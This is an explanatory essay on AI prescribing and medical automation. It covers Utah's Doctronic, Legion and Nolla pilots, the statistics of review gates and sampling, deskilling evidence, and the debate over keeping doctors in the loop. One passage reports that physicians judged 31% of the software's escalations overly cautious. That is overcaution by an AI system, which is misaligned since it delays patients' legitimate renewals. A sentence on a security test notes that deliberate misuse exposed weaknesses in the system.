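
On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued mainly that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions and check whether the drug still works. For example, a patient taking apixaban, one of the blood thinners on the list, may need a lower dose after turning 80 if their kidneys have weakened, so repeating last year's prescription could be a mistake.

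Doctronic agrees in its proposal that renewals need an assessment, but adds that clinicians often renew a drug without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's interview may be more thorough than what it replaces. The pilot is not designed to test this, because it compares the software with physicians who review its work, not with the usual renewal process.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every decision. It added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and it invited the board to help study the results. This is a good answer for the first phase but a weaker one to the board's objection, which applies mostly to the phases in which nobody reviews a renewal until the patient may already be taking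 the drug.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had raised different problems: thin evidence before launch, no plans for an independent evaluation, and terms of service that disclaimed liability. The evidence in Doctronic's proposal did come from diagnosing new illnesses, which is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsuitable. In 500 urgent-care consultations, Doctronic's software chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%.

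Utah has since acted on some of this. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list an outside evaluation and clearer liability terms. The board now has a working group that discusses pilots with the office.

As of July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). Its executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and it could continue after that only if the office decided to extend it.

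### What five months of reviews found

Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data for the first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

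That second figure is generous. Apparently nobody took a second look at the renewals that the first physician had approved, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. Even the 91% depends on information the software had gathered, so the reviewer would miss any drug left out of it, such as the nitrofurantoin in the pneumonia case.

The state also told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair standard for judgement calls, but whether that level of agreement is good enough depends on the cases where reviewers and the software disagree. The state's analysis rated the risk in those cases as generally mild.

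Physicians considered 31% of the escalations, about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. The state was content with that level of caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more requests. Patients would then get their drugs more easily, but the physicians' reviews so far would cover only an earlier, more cautious version. Any such change should bring a new round of prior approval, at least for the kinds of cases that the software used to escalate.

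### A first prescription for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October 2026, lets software write an initial prescription. Adults in Utah answer questions and scan their faces from five angles with a phone, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan for acne. It can prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

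A third company, Legion, renews psychiatric drugs under stricter numerical targets, which the Utah Department of Commerce has published. The table combines these targets with the original Doctronic agreement, as amended, and with Nolla's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
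| Prior approval | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later sampling | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

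Nolla also needs written approval from the state and a record of no serious adverse events. According to the state's description, the software must also not have missed any hard stops, which are rules that should always block a prescription, such as the one on pregnancy. After a severe adverse event, the company has 24 hours to tell the state and must return to full physician review.

The software was already prescribing for some patients when KSL published *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In the pilot's first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before it reaches a patient.

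The state says it treats a first prescription as a bigger step than a renewal. The software does have to do more, because it must make a diagnosis and choose a drug, but some renewals could cause more harm. The wrong acne cream will probably irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient can see the result. With a blood thinner at the wrong dose, the first sign may be a stroke or a bleed. The acne pilot is therefore closer to the insulin pump in how quickly errors show, while errors in some of Doctronic's renewals can be both slow to appear and serious.

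### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians follow *n* prescriptions and find no serious event. The true rate may still be above zero. If each prescription has a probability *p* of causing an event, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p \approx 3/n$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

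| Cases with no event | Highest plausible rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean record if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

A gate of 250 cases would usually stop software that seriously harms one patient in 100, but about three times out of four it would let through software that harms one in 1,000. If software with that lower rate went on to issue 100,000 prescriptions, it would cause about 100 serious events.

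The calculation also shows why Utah's change from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 per drug group was an improvement. If only 10 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, finding no serious events among those 10 would have been compatible with a true rate of up to 26% for blood thinner renewals. A group that mixes common blood pressure tablets with rarer heart drugs could still reach 250 with hardly any prescriptions for the heart drugs.

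Nolla's first gate is weaker than the table suggests for another reason. Two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, so an absence of serious events would reflect the combined performance of the software and the physicians. Only the rate at which the physicians reject prescriptions is evidence about the software alone. If they agree with 95 out of 100, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns the strength of a cream or an unnoticed pregnancy, so the separate rule about hard stops is useful. Only the second stage, with up to 500 patients, tests what happens when the software prescribes by itself.

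All of this assumes that someone would notice an event. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is more reassuring about sudden, obvious reactions than about gradual harm. A patient who stays on an unsuitable drug for another 90 days may get worse slowly, without the patient or a later doctor connecting the decline with the renewal.

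The figures also come from ordinary patients. An outside security test of Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse it. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the release of controlled drugs. Even a large number of routine renewals cannot test that judgement, because people who try to deceive the software may be rare among the first few hundred users and common later.

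### Checking one prescription in ten

Once a pilot reaches its last phase, physicians look only at a sample. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and each has a 0.5% chance of containing an error. There will be about five errors. If a physician reviews 100 prescriptions at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$

The review finds nothing wrong in about 60% of months. The chance of having found at least one error reaches 95% after six months, when the software has made about 30 errors, most of them unreviewed. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the chance of finding an error in a given month falls to 22%. It is also about 22% with a 10% sample if the reviewing physician recognises only half of the errors, which is plausible when the physician depends on the software's own account of the patient.

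Reviewing a sample of prescriptions can still detect a large rise in errors. If an update suddenly made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a review of 100 would almost certainly reveal it. However, sampling does not protect patients whose prescriptions are not reviewed, and it cannot distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% within a month or two.

Nolla promises to review every escalation and reported side effect, which adds checks where problems are already visible. To find hidden errors, a company could make better use of the same physician hours by reviewing a larger share of the cases that could do more harm. For instance, physicians could continue to review every Doctronic renewal for a blood thinner but only one in fifty for vitamin D. They would also have to ask some patients directly how they are and what else they take.

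## What is left for the clinician

When a machine chooses or carries out the treatment, the clinician usually still has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Psychologists who studied factories and cockpits argued decades ago that both tasks are harder than they look.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuously. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

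Monitoring is one of the tasks left over. Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem arises when a plant installs a computer because it decides better than the operator. The operator then has no good standard for checking its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

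The other remaining task is taking over when the machine fails, which requires skill and an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over from a failed machine doesn't have that time. Something is usually wrong with the process at that moment too, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

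Suppose a hospital has let the Prescriber program choose antibiotics for pneumonia for a year. One night a patient gets worse on the drug it chose, her kidneys begin to fail, and the program hands her case to the night doctor. The doctor has never met her and must now make one of the hardest choices of the year with little recent practice, because the program has handled all the easy cases.

Bainbridge's argument rests on scattered evidence rather than measurement, and it fits some parts of medicine better than others. An anaesthetist may have seconds to take over, while a doctor reviewing a prescription renewal can usually take a day to read the record. More time lets clinicians catch up on the patient's condition, but it doesn't restore skills they have lost.

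### What the pooled experiments measured

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey quantified part of this argument by analysing 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant that the machine did more of a function or took over a later one. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the results with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no relation.

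| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. It also reduced reported workload, but this effect was only borderline significant, and in two experiments people reported more workload with more automation. Onnasch and her colleagues found no moderate degree of automation that brought the benefits without the risk.

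Six of the experiments compared a machine that only supplied or analysed information with one that also supported the choice of action. The correlations were stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people remember a situation better when they have to choose an action themselves.

This is the main evidence that the step from analysis to decision selection is the risky one, but there is less of it than there appears to be. According to the published table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey helped conduct both.

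The 18 experiments came from fields such as process control, air traffic control and drone control, and none tested clinicians. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four used participants other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. This result doesn't rule out an effect in experts, because the analysis counted any difference that missed statistical significance as no difference. The size of the effect in experienced doctors remains unknown. A hospital could learn more by switching off its own system in a simulator and watching what its staff do.

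### A drill that stops itself

Manzey also worked with surgeons in Leipzig on an experiment closer to medicine. Participants drilled infected bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, close to the facial nerve and a large vein. A navigation system tracked the drill and stopped it at the edge of a protected zone. Fourteen beginners, all medical students or new doctors, did the operation once with the system and once without.

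| | With automatic stopping | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that injured a protected structure | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Average time | 100 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Reported workload, from 0 to 20 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers about the patient's anatomy, out of 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The injuries would have been serious in a real patient, but the difference between three injuries and none could be chance in a group this small. Heart rates rose less with the system, which suggests the protection made the work less stressful in one respect. The extra time and frustration came largely from false stops, for example when the camera lost sight of the drill. Awareness was worse on only one of four measures, since participants could still judge how close the drill was to danger.

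In a later experiment, 18 surgeons also tried a less automated version that gave them information about distance and left the decisions to them. It had the same safety benefits as automatic stopping but added less time and workload. In a review of surgical navigation, Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017) similarly distinguish systems that only inform surgeons from systems that intervene in their decisions and actions. The results fit the idea that the drawbacks come from automating decision selection, but a drill with fewer false stops might have done much better. The experiment with beginners also didn't test the most worrying failure, in which a surgeon relies on the drill to stop and it keeps going.

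### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on deskilling in medicine comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which dates were randomly assigned to have the software on or off.

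Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

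Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Doctors' workload also increased. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. The extra work may have made doctors look less carefully, whether or not they had used AI. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it cannot separate these explanations.

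It is also unclear how much the drop mattered for patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare.

The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten their skills in three months. A change in attention is more plausible. In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, as if waiting for its marks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding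 what to remove. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anything else improved.

In a reply printed with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials. Existing randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8.1 points on average. The researchers argued that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, doctors in the control groups of some of those trials may have performed worse than ordinary doctors, which would exaggerate the benefit.

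A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose AI adds 8.1 points to a doctor's original detection rate when it is on, and having used it costs 6.0 points when it is off. If *q* is the share of examinations with AI, overall detection improves only if

$8.1q > 6.0(1-q)$

so *q* must exceed 43%. If the 8.1 points are instead a gain over doctors who have already lost 6.0, AI lifts them only 2.1 points above where they started, and *q* must exceed 74%. Neither input is reliable enough to guide a purchase, but the calculation shows that a clinic that uses AI in only some of its rooms could end up finding fewer adenomas overall.

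### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. A trainee who starts with AI may never learn to find them without it, and this would be harder to detect. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's results before and after it installs the software, but it has no pre-AI results for the trainee. Experienced staff can also cover for gaps in trainees' knowledge for as long as they remain. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automated plants in 1983. The operators who monitored the machines then had learned to run the process by hand, but their successors would not learn to do so.

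In *Automation in Surgery*, a survey of 213 German surgeons, respondents thought navigation systems might cause a loss of skill, but only among inexperienced colleagues.

A second experiment with the self-stopping drill found no such effect. Twenty-one medical students practised the ear operation five times, 11 with the system and 10 without, and then everyone operated without it. Both groups had improved, and nobody injured a protected structure. The students who used the system may still have learned the operation because it blocked mistakes while they did the drilling and could see the bone for themselves. But five sessions are a small part of a surgeon's training, and with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A program that made the decision for students would also give them much less to practise.

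Easy cases have training value that a list of tasks to automate can miss. Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Utopia versus dystopia*, interviewed 72 clinicians, developers, regulators and others involved with medical AI. Most wanted to automate only some clinical tasks, and they tended to consider simple, repetitive and tedious ones the most suitable. A straightforward chest film is tedious for a radiologist with 20 years' experience, but a trainee may need to see hundreds to learn what normal looks like.

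Not every skill lost to automation is worth saving. One clinician in the interviews recalled that pathologists used to mix their own reagents, a job machines now do. Van de Sande and colleagues sensibly suggest asking whether people will still need the skill when the automation is missing, impaired or misleading. A laboratory can often send its samples elsewhere when a machine breaks, but a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy has to find the adenomas even without the software.

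### Signing without checking

Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every antibiotic that the Adviser recommends. The night doctor has an hour to review 40 recommendations. A proper check of the patient's allergies, kidney function, other drugs and X-ray takes six minutes, so the doctor can check 10 and must then sign the other 30 unread or leave those patients without treatment. If a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin because of an unread recommendation, the record will still show that a doctor approved it.

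People normally deserve blame for harm only if they could have known about it and prevented it. The doctor could have rejected any of the 40 recommendations but had no time to find out which one to reject. The managers who decided on 40 an hour had more control over the outcome, but their names are not on the prescription. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

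It is fair to expect a senior doctor who knows about the problem and can change the staffing to refuse to sign. But a junior doctor who refuses at three in the morning leaves 30 sick people waiting, so it is fair to expect that doctor to treat the sickest patients first and report the problem, but not to solve it alone.

Utah eased some of the pressure on signers by agreeing not to discipline physicians merely for being named on renewals that Doctronic's software authorised. This is fair to the physicians, but if a patient is harmed, someone still needs to be held responsible. A more accurate record, stating "allergies and kidney function checked" or "not reviewed", would show investigators what the doctor had done and managers how often nobody had checked.

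But time alone doesn't give a doctor control. If the Adviser chooses better than the doctor on average, a doctor who overrules it on instinct will often be wrong. Bainbridge called the monitor's task in such cases impossible, but a doctor can do it with information the program lacks, such as the woman's own account of which drugs she has been taking.

### Can supervision be made real?

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these are failures of staffing and design, which hospitals can fix. Van de Sande and colleagues want clinicians to stay competent with and without AI. They recommend measuring performance separately in each case, scheduling regular practice with the AI off, and designing screens that show how uncertain the AI is and what visual evidence its marks are based on.

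Giving doctors enough time to check is the simplest remedy, but it uses up much of the time automation saves. If the night doctor would need eight minutes to choose an antibiotic without the Adviser, approving its choice in 90 seconds saves 81% of that time, while checking it properly in six minutes saves only 25%. A hospital that bought the program for the larger saving was relying on doctors not to check properly. Results are better when people keep part of the original task instead of inspecting finished answers. In the MASAI trial, radiologists still read every mammogram at least once, and they found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

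Measuring a doctor's performance without AI takes many examinations. Suppose one doctor's detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual significance level, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI from before the change and 820 from after it. The doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital can therefore detect a drop of this size across a whole department, but not in one doctor within a few months.

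The Polish results also raise doubts about practice with the AI off. In the second period, the doctors worked without the software in 47% of their examinations, and their detection rate without it was still lower than before. If AI caused the drop, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, which Bainbridge considered essential for building this kind of knowledge. In ordinary work without AI, nobody tells doctors what they missed. With a recorded colonoscopy, a doctor could search alone and then see which adenomas other experts had found.

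Training for breakdowns has limits as well. A general course may not be enough, since 20 hours of instruction in using AI did not protect physicians from errors planted in ChatGPT's answers. Simulators let staff practise rare failures, but only those someone has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice at taking over. A hospital that buys such a system to save staff time would have to use some of that time for training.

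## Is automation a neutral starting point?

Critics of medical AI often complain that it treats automation as the default. The complaint can mean three different things:

- Developers train software to reproduce the clinician's answer, because agreement with clinicians is easy to measure.
- Hospitals assume that a task stays the same when a machine takes it over.
- Policymakers let machines take over a task unless someone shows that this does harm.

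A hospital can avoid one of these mistakes and still make another. For example, it might demand strong evidence before it buys a program but misjudge how the program will change its wards.

### Copying the doctor's answer

Suppose a company wants to build the Adviser, the program that recommends an antibiotic for the woman with pneumonia. Good clinical reasoning is hard to define and harder to score. But hospital records show which drug doctors chose for thousands of earlier patients, so the company can train the program to predict those choices and report how often it succeeds. Sokol and colleagues call this kind of imitation a "tractable proxy objective", since developers can optimise it directly and compare the result with experts.

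The records also contain doctors' mistakes and habits. Doctors give newborns antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis, and Sokol and colleagues cite some estimates that more than 98% of these babies don't need the drugs or get them for too long. A program that matched the doctors' decisions perfectly would overtreat just as many babies.

Another problem is that the program gives the doctor a finished answer. Sokol and colleagues argue that these answers "compete with and curtail" the doctor's judgement. Experiments support this claim when the answer is wrong. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, Bihorac (2026) describes a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians in which systematically biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the clinicians' unaided level. But good advice usually raises accuracy, so a finished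 answer is not harmful in itself.

Developers can often train a program on something better than a doctor's opinion, such as a biopsy result or whether a cancer appeared within two years. Copying doctors can also be useful, because a doctor may treat similar patients differently from one day to the next, while a program that copies a careful doctor applies the same standard at any hour. The objection to training on doctors' opinions is strongest where no later result shows who was right. This is often true of sepsis, which a patient can have even when no test finds bacteria.

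### Swapping a person for a machine

The Fitts list compares people and machines function by function, as if a designer could move a function from one to the other without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this method in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

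Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, explain why designers can't simply swap a machine for a person. Automating part of a task makes people and machines depend on each other in new ways. When an AI scribe writes the note, for instance, the doctor has two new tasks. They have to say examination findings aloud so that the scribe can record them, and check the draft before their memory of the visit fades.

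Even machines aren't always interchangeable. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a Northwestern University laboratory, describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers built a diagnostic system from the best AI agent for each step. That system was right in 67.7% of cases, while a system of individually weaker agents that worked better together was right in 77.4%.

De Winter and Dodou reply that designers can use theories of this kind to decide what to think about, but not whether to automate a particular function. They add that such theories are hard to test. The first complaint is fair, because a hospital still has to decide whether the Adviser or the doctor picks the drug. But Dekker and Woods's argument implies that comparing the program with the doctor on the same cases will miss the new work the program creates, so the hospital also has to compare whole wards with and without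 the program.

Some automation is close to neutral. Doctors rely on laboratory results and MRI scans without knowing how the machines that produce them work. Sokol and colleagues point out that this is safe because manufacturers, regulators and trained staff take responsibility for keeping the machines reliable.

### Decisions with one right answer, several or none

Sokol and colleagues also propose a limit on what machines should decide, based on the type of decision.

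| Type of decision | Meaning | Example for the woman with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | The problem is well defined and has one best answer | Adding up her CURB-65 score |
| Semi-structured | Several answers would work, and ranking them takes both analysis and the decision-maker's input | Choosing among three suitable antibiotics |
| Unstructured | No answer is right for everyone, because it depends on personal preferences | Deciding whether she should go on a ventilator if she gets much worse |

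Some researchers consider automation suitable for structured decisions in a stable setting, where new patients resemble those the machine learned from. But many medical decisions are semi-structured, so there may be no single "optimal" recommendation, and a program that presents its recommendation assertively may discourage doctors from looking for a better one.

This is a good reason to keep the Prescriber away from the ventilator decision, but it doesn't work as a general rule. Choosing the heart rate at which a defibrillator starts treatment means weighing the risk of needless shocks against the risk of untreated emergencies, and several settings are defensible. Once a cardiologist has chosen one, the device only has to apply it. Settling the trade-off in advance can thus turn a semi-structured decision into a structured one. It then matters who settles it and whether a patient with different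 priorities can have a different setting.

The type of a decision can also change as knowledge grows. Sokol and colleagues describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised developing infections in babies before the blood results arrived, but could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues by reviewing individual incidents, and staff now learn them in a training programme. Some of the cues are the opposite of the signs in adults. Fitts anticipated this kind of change in a 1962 passage quoted by de Winter and Dodou, where he wrote that failure to build a machine as good as a person at some function "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology.

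The type of decision also doesn't show how dangerous an error would be. If three antibiotics all suit the woman, it hardly matters which one the machine picks. The dose of the blood thinner apixaban follows fairly clear rules about age, weight and kidney function, but a program that applies them to an outdated kidney test could cause a serious bleed.

Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition*, propose a stricter test by asking whether a system has proved reliable for a particular condition, phase of care, setting, professional role, task and degree of authority. They argue that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success in another, and cite an analysis in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance on outside data. This test is a better guide than the type of decision, but there are billions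 of combinations, so hospitals will have to assume that some results carry over, for instance from one ward to the next.

### Tools that leave the answer open

Sokol and colleagues would rather build software for augmentation, which leaves the answer to the doctor. For the woman with pneumonia, it could take several forms:

- **Comparing options.** The program sets out three antibiotics, with the benefits and risks of each for someone of her age and kidney function.
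- **Testing a hypothesis.** The doctor enters "pneumonia", and the program lists the findings for and against it. Her fever and the new patch fit, but they would also fit a drug reaction, and her drug history is incomplete.
- **Prompting reconsideration.** Before the doctor signs the order, the screen asks what else could explain the patch. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing.
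- **Projecting the future.** The program estimates how she will be in two days if she stays in hospital or goes home, and how the estimate would change if a pending blood test came back high.

Tools that only list options or gather evidence are not neutral either. A program that lists three antibiotics leaves out all the others, and one that collects evidence for and against pneumonia filters it by some standard of relevance. A doctor who disputes a recommendation might still not think to question how the options or evidence were selected.

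The evidence for them is thin. Sokol and colleagues call research in this direction "rudimentary" and say it mostly concerns explanations for programs that still give an answer. Some trials offer closer evidence. In 2015, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues reported an experiment in which 297 British family doctors diagnosed simulated patients. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses before they started asking questions were right about 6 percentage points more often than those without a list. A list shown after the questioning made no clear difference, so the timing may matter a great deal. A list can also do harm, as GPT-4's ranked diagnoses did for radiologists when the top one was wrong.

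The results for cognitive forcing are mixed. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, about 200 people recruited online used advice from an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were given explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. In 2014, Jonathan Sherbino's team reported that teaching medical students to question their first diagnosis did not reduce their errors.

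The trial in which GPT-4 criticised both its own answer and the physician's comes closest to a test with a modern language model. But GPT-4 also gave its own diagnoses, so it is unclear how much the criticism contributed to the physicians' higher scores. None of these experiments measured what happened to real patients.

### The case against keeping doctors in the loop

If a machine alone does as well as a doctor with its help, the doctor's involvement needs a justification. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this case in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. They argued that large language models already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI that works alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical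 workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the studies they rely on:

- Physicians judged 159 simulated consultations. They approved of how Google's AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty doctors of internal medicine did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
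- A Microsoft system that chose tests within a budget solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, at 19.1% lower cost. The doctors had to manage without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once AI alone is better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work will make care worse. They cite the pooled analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. The causes they name include deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

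In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel argued that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to add an error than to remove one. Among a million patients, such an AI would get 1,000 wrong. A doctor who wrongly overruled just 0.1% of its right answers would add 999 errors, and would have to correct all 1,000 of the AI's errors to reduce the total. But the language models in the trials with physicians were right in roughly 65% to 90% of cases, so a careful doctor would have much more to correct.

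The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, for example with unusual cases. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the central claim unproven for this reason. Emanuel responds that unsettled rules on liability, regulation and payment are holding back the real-world studies that could prove it. Two authors also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the virtual care company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

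Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, took up the argument in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), which includes a reply by Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler. Wachter and the two co-authors disagreed about whether AI needs a doctor to find out the facts. In an Oxford study, laypeople who described a case to a chatbot got much worse diagnoses than the chatbot produced from the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that one of them reduced the worst headache of a patient's life to a "bad headache". That is a real flaw in the study, but patients also leave things out of their own histories, as the woman with pneumonia might leave out her bladder infection. The judges were satisfied with even AMIE's medication histories in only 68% of cases, though they were satisfied with the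 doctors' in just 45%.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study of 461 real online visits. An AI interviewed each patient and recommended treatment, and judges rated its recommendations above those of the physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists the study's limits. Most patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and the judges were not blinded.

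Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has the right facts, and that doctors may get in its way. He still objects that doctors may do other work that goes unnoticed until they are replaced, just as a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover later that he also hailed taxis, greeted guests and kept thieves out. Dekker and Woods make the same argument. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't endanger lives, whereas keeping a doctor in a role that AI performs better can.

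### Waiting has victims too

Human care also harms people. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were taking drugs considered inappropriate for their age. AI's errors have to be compared with harms like these, though the figures don't show that AI would do better.

The comparison changes again when patients would otherwise get no care. Suppose that 100 people with diabetes have damaged retinas. If they all have an AI examination at their usual clinic and it detects 87% of cases, 87 people learn that they need treatment. If a specialist would detect every case but only 22% of them see one, 22 people find out. These rates come from separate studies of different patients, and human graders could also read photographs from the clinic. But the specialist in this example already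 detects every case, so requiring greater accuracy would not help the 78 people who never see one.

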